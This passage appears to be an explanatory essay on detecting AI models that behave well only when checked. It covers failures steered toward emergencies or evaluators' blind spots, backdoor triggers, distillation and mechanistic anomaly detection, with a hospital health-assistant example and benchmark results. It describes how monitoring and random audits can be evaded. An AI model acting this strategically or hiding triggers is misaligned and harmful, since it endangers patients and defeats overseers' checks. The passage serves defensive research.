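A model that behaves strategically chooses its actions partly for their effect on whether people will trust or correct it. It might give good answers when it predicts that people will check them and pursue a different aim otherwise. Plaut treats the move from supervised to unsupervised use as itself a distribution shift, and as the one that triggers this kind of deception.

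A detector for unusual questions would probably miss the shift. A question about a cold has the same wording whether or not a clinician will read the reply, so its distance from the 3,000 checked questions is also the same. The model's confidence might not fall either, because the shift may be strategic and not a result of uncertainty.

The clinicians' 3,000 failure-free checks would also be weaker evidence, because they would limit the failure rate to about 0.1% only in situations where the model predicts a check. To estimate the failure rate in other situations, the hospital has to sample real replies in a way the model cannot predict, for example by choosing them at random after they have been sent.

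### One hundred failures in a million requests

Suppose the assistant fails on 100 of a million requests, and 1,000 of those requests come from people with a life-threatening emergency. If the failures are random, the expected number among the emergencies is 0.1. If the model chooses which requests to fail on, all 100 failures could be among the emergencies, and one emergency in ten would get a bad answer even though the overall failure rate is still 0.01%.

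The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises this problem in its research agenda. Guarantees from learning theory usually give a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. The theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they occur.

A random audit of all the replies is a poor way to find such failures. A sample of 1,000 from the million replies has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 100 bad ones. If the hospital instead reviews just 30 randomly chosen emergency replies, and one in ten is bad, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. It therefore makes sense to concentrate checks where a failure would do the most harm, provided people know where that is.

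A model could also make errors where evaluators are least likely to catch them. Suppose clinicians miss a third of all errors but 95% of errors about drug interactions. If all the model's errors are about drug interactions, a recorded error rate of 0.1% corresponds to a true rate of 2%.

UK AISI lists this kind of systematic human error as an open problem for training by debate. One proposal is to assume that people are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions, then check whether an opponent who chose those questions could reverse the conclusion. If so, the system reports that it is uncertain. A conclusion that depends on a single human judgement fails this test whenever that judgement could be wrong, while one that follows from a majority of five separate judgements survives any two mistakes.

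### When a hidden trigger can be detected

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a system behave differently on rare inputs, called triggers. An attacker might plant one in a model, and researchers also use backdoors to imitate a model that behaves well until a particular opportunity arises. Ordinary testing will almost never find a trigger. If one question in a billion is a trigger, 3,000 random checks have about a three in a million chance of including one.

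It is still sometimes possible to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Suppose that the assistant only has to decide whether a message needs urgent care, and that the right decisions follow one of N possible rules. Clinicians label n randomly drawn messages, and we keep every rule that matches all their labels. A rule that is wrong on more than a share γ of messages matches them all with probability at most (1 − γ)^n, so the chance that any such rule remains is at most

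N · e^(−γn).

For each new message, we take the majority vote of the remaining rules and flag the assistant's decision if it differs. Each remaining rule is wrong on at most a fraction γ of messages, so the majority vote is wrong on at most a fraction 2γ.

If 100 bits are enough to describe each rule, N is 2^100. With 3,000 correct labels and 95% confidence, γ is about 2.4%. The vote then catches at least 95% of triggers drawn at random from ordinary messages and wrongly flags at most 5% of a sound assistant's decisions. The vote needs no example of a trigger, because it compares the assistant's decision with what the checked cases imply.

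This fails if an attacker can choose a trigger on which the remaining rules are wrong, or if the possible rules are too complex. With a billion bits per rule, reaching γ = 1% would take about 70 billion labels. Rejectron has a similar problem with large networks.

Computation is a further obstacle, because nobody can list 2^100 rules. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied a similar game in 2024, in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that with unlimited computation, the VC dimension of the class of rules essentially determines whether a defender can succeed. With realistic computation, a defender can succeed for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defender can succeed for general programs, even with access to the whole program. This is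 a worst-case result, and a backdoor that arises in ordinary training may be much easier to find.

In theory, a person could have a powerful but untrusted AI count the rules. They could use an interactive proof, in which a slow checker questions a powerful prover and almost certainly catches any false claim about the count. But to answer honestly, the AI would have to do computations far beyond any real machine.

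### Removing a trigger without finding it

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy another model's answers. If one question in a billion triggers bad behaviour in the original model, a set of 10 million ordinary questions has at most a 1% chance of containing any such question. The student's training data would then probably include no examples of the bad behaviour, and nobody would have to find the trigger.

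The student's answer to a trigger depends on how it generalises. If it gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong, it should get about 99% of triggers drawn at random from those questions right, but this gives no assurance about a trigger that an attacker chose. Distillation also doesn't settle how the student will behave when nobody is checking. A student that always behaves well and one that behaves well only under supervision could both give good answers in training, much as the coffee robot's training was consistent with several views about vases.

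For some mathematical functions, a system can remove the effect of a trigger at the moment of use. Suppose the correct function is linear, with whole-number inputs and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. To compute f(x), we pick a random r and use

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Each of the two inputs on the right is random on its own. If a share ε of inputs are triggers, the probability that neither is a trigger is at least 1 − 2ε, even if x itself is one. Patients' questions have no comparable structure, so there is no obvious way to apply this to the health assistant.

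### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether an output came from the same kind of internal process as the outputs on a trusted set of cases. The same output can come from different processes. For instance, a classifier might label a picture "airplane" because it shows wings, or because an attacker trained it to give that label whenever a certain pattern appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) notes that, unlike most backdoor detection, the method does not assume that rare words or patterns cause the unusual behaviour.

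Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by making many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure how strongly the model still supports its original output on the new input, and how well it does on the trusted cases. A change that makes the model worse at recognizing wings should affect its answers on all pictures of real airplanes together, but barely affect an answer that depends on the attacker's pattern. The method flags the new input if its results barely correlate with those of the trusted cases.

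Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work for a hidden mechanism. A mechanism that used the weights on which normal answers depend most would damage those answers, and ordinary testing would reveal it. To stay hidden, it has to rely mainly on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, so its results vary separately from those of the trusted cases.

The language models were trained to give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger was present. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered from normal cases. Its middle columns show methods that use the model's internal activations.

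| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four earlier methods | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, 2 billion parameters | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, 8 billion parameters | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Trigger that depends on context | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the difference | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are impressive, especially in the last two rows, where distance between activations either does little better than chance or falls well short of what is needed. But anyone reading the hostile replies would have noticed that they were hostile, so the tests do not show that the method can distinguish two acceptable-looking answers with different causes. A further experiment with "quirky" models, which follow different rules for different characters, comes closer to showing this. The method separated cases by the rule behind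 the answer as well as by the answer itself.

Results on image classifiers were weaker when the attack was rare in training. Keenan and colleagues used a score that is 0.5 if a defence changes nothing and 1 if it stops every attack without harming normal accuracy. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their method scored 0.93 and the best earlier method scored 0.83. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

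As with other detectors, false alarms are a problem when failures are rare. If the method caught all 100 bad replies in a million but also flagged 1% of the others, only about one in 100 flagged replies would be bad. The method also needs far more computation than checking the activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm cases already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

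The trusted set is a harder problem for the health assistant. The clinicians' 3,000 verdicts show that the answers were acceptable, but the method requires cases in which the process that produced the answers was also sound. If the assistant answered well only because it expected a check, the trusted cases would contain the process that the hospital wants to detect.

### Asking for help as part of training

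A misaligned agent could hide its uncertainty, so Plaut wants requests for help to shape the agent's training rather than to catch a hostile model after deployment. The agent should learn to be uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to ask for help.

Suppose the coffee robot gains 1 point for knocking the vase aside if nobody cares about the vase, but loses 10 if people do. Going around the vase scores 0, and asking first loses 0.1 points. If the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that people care, knocking the vase aside scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average. Asking scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average, because the robot can go around the vase if it learns that people care. If the robot is certain that nobody cares, it expects 1 point for knocking the vase aside and only 0.9 for asking first, so it does not ask.

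This is a reasonable aim, but the protection then depends on the training having worked. An agent that is already certain of a wrong goal has no reason to ask, so the hospital would need checks that do not rely on the agent's cooperation, such as unannounced reviews of emergency replies.
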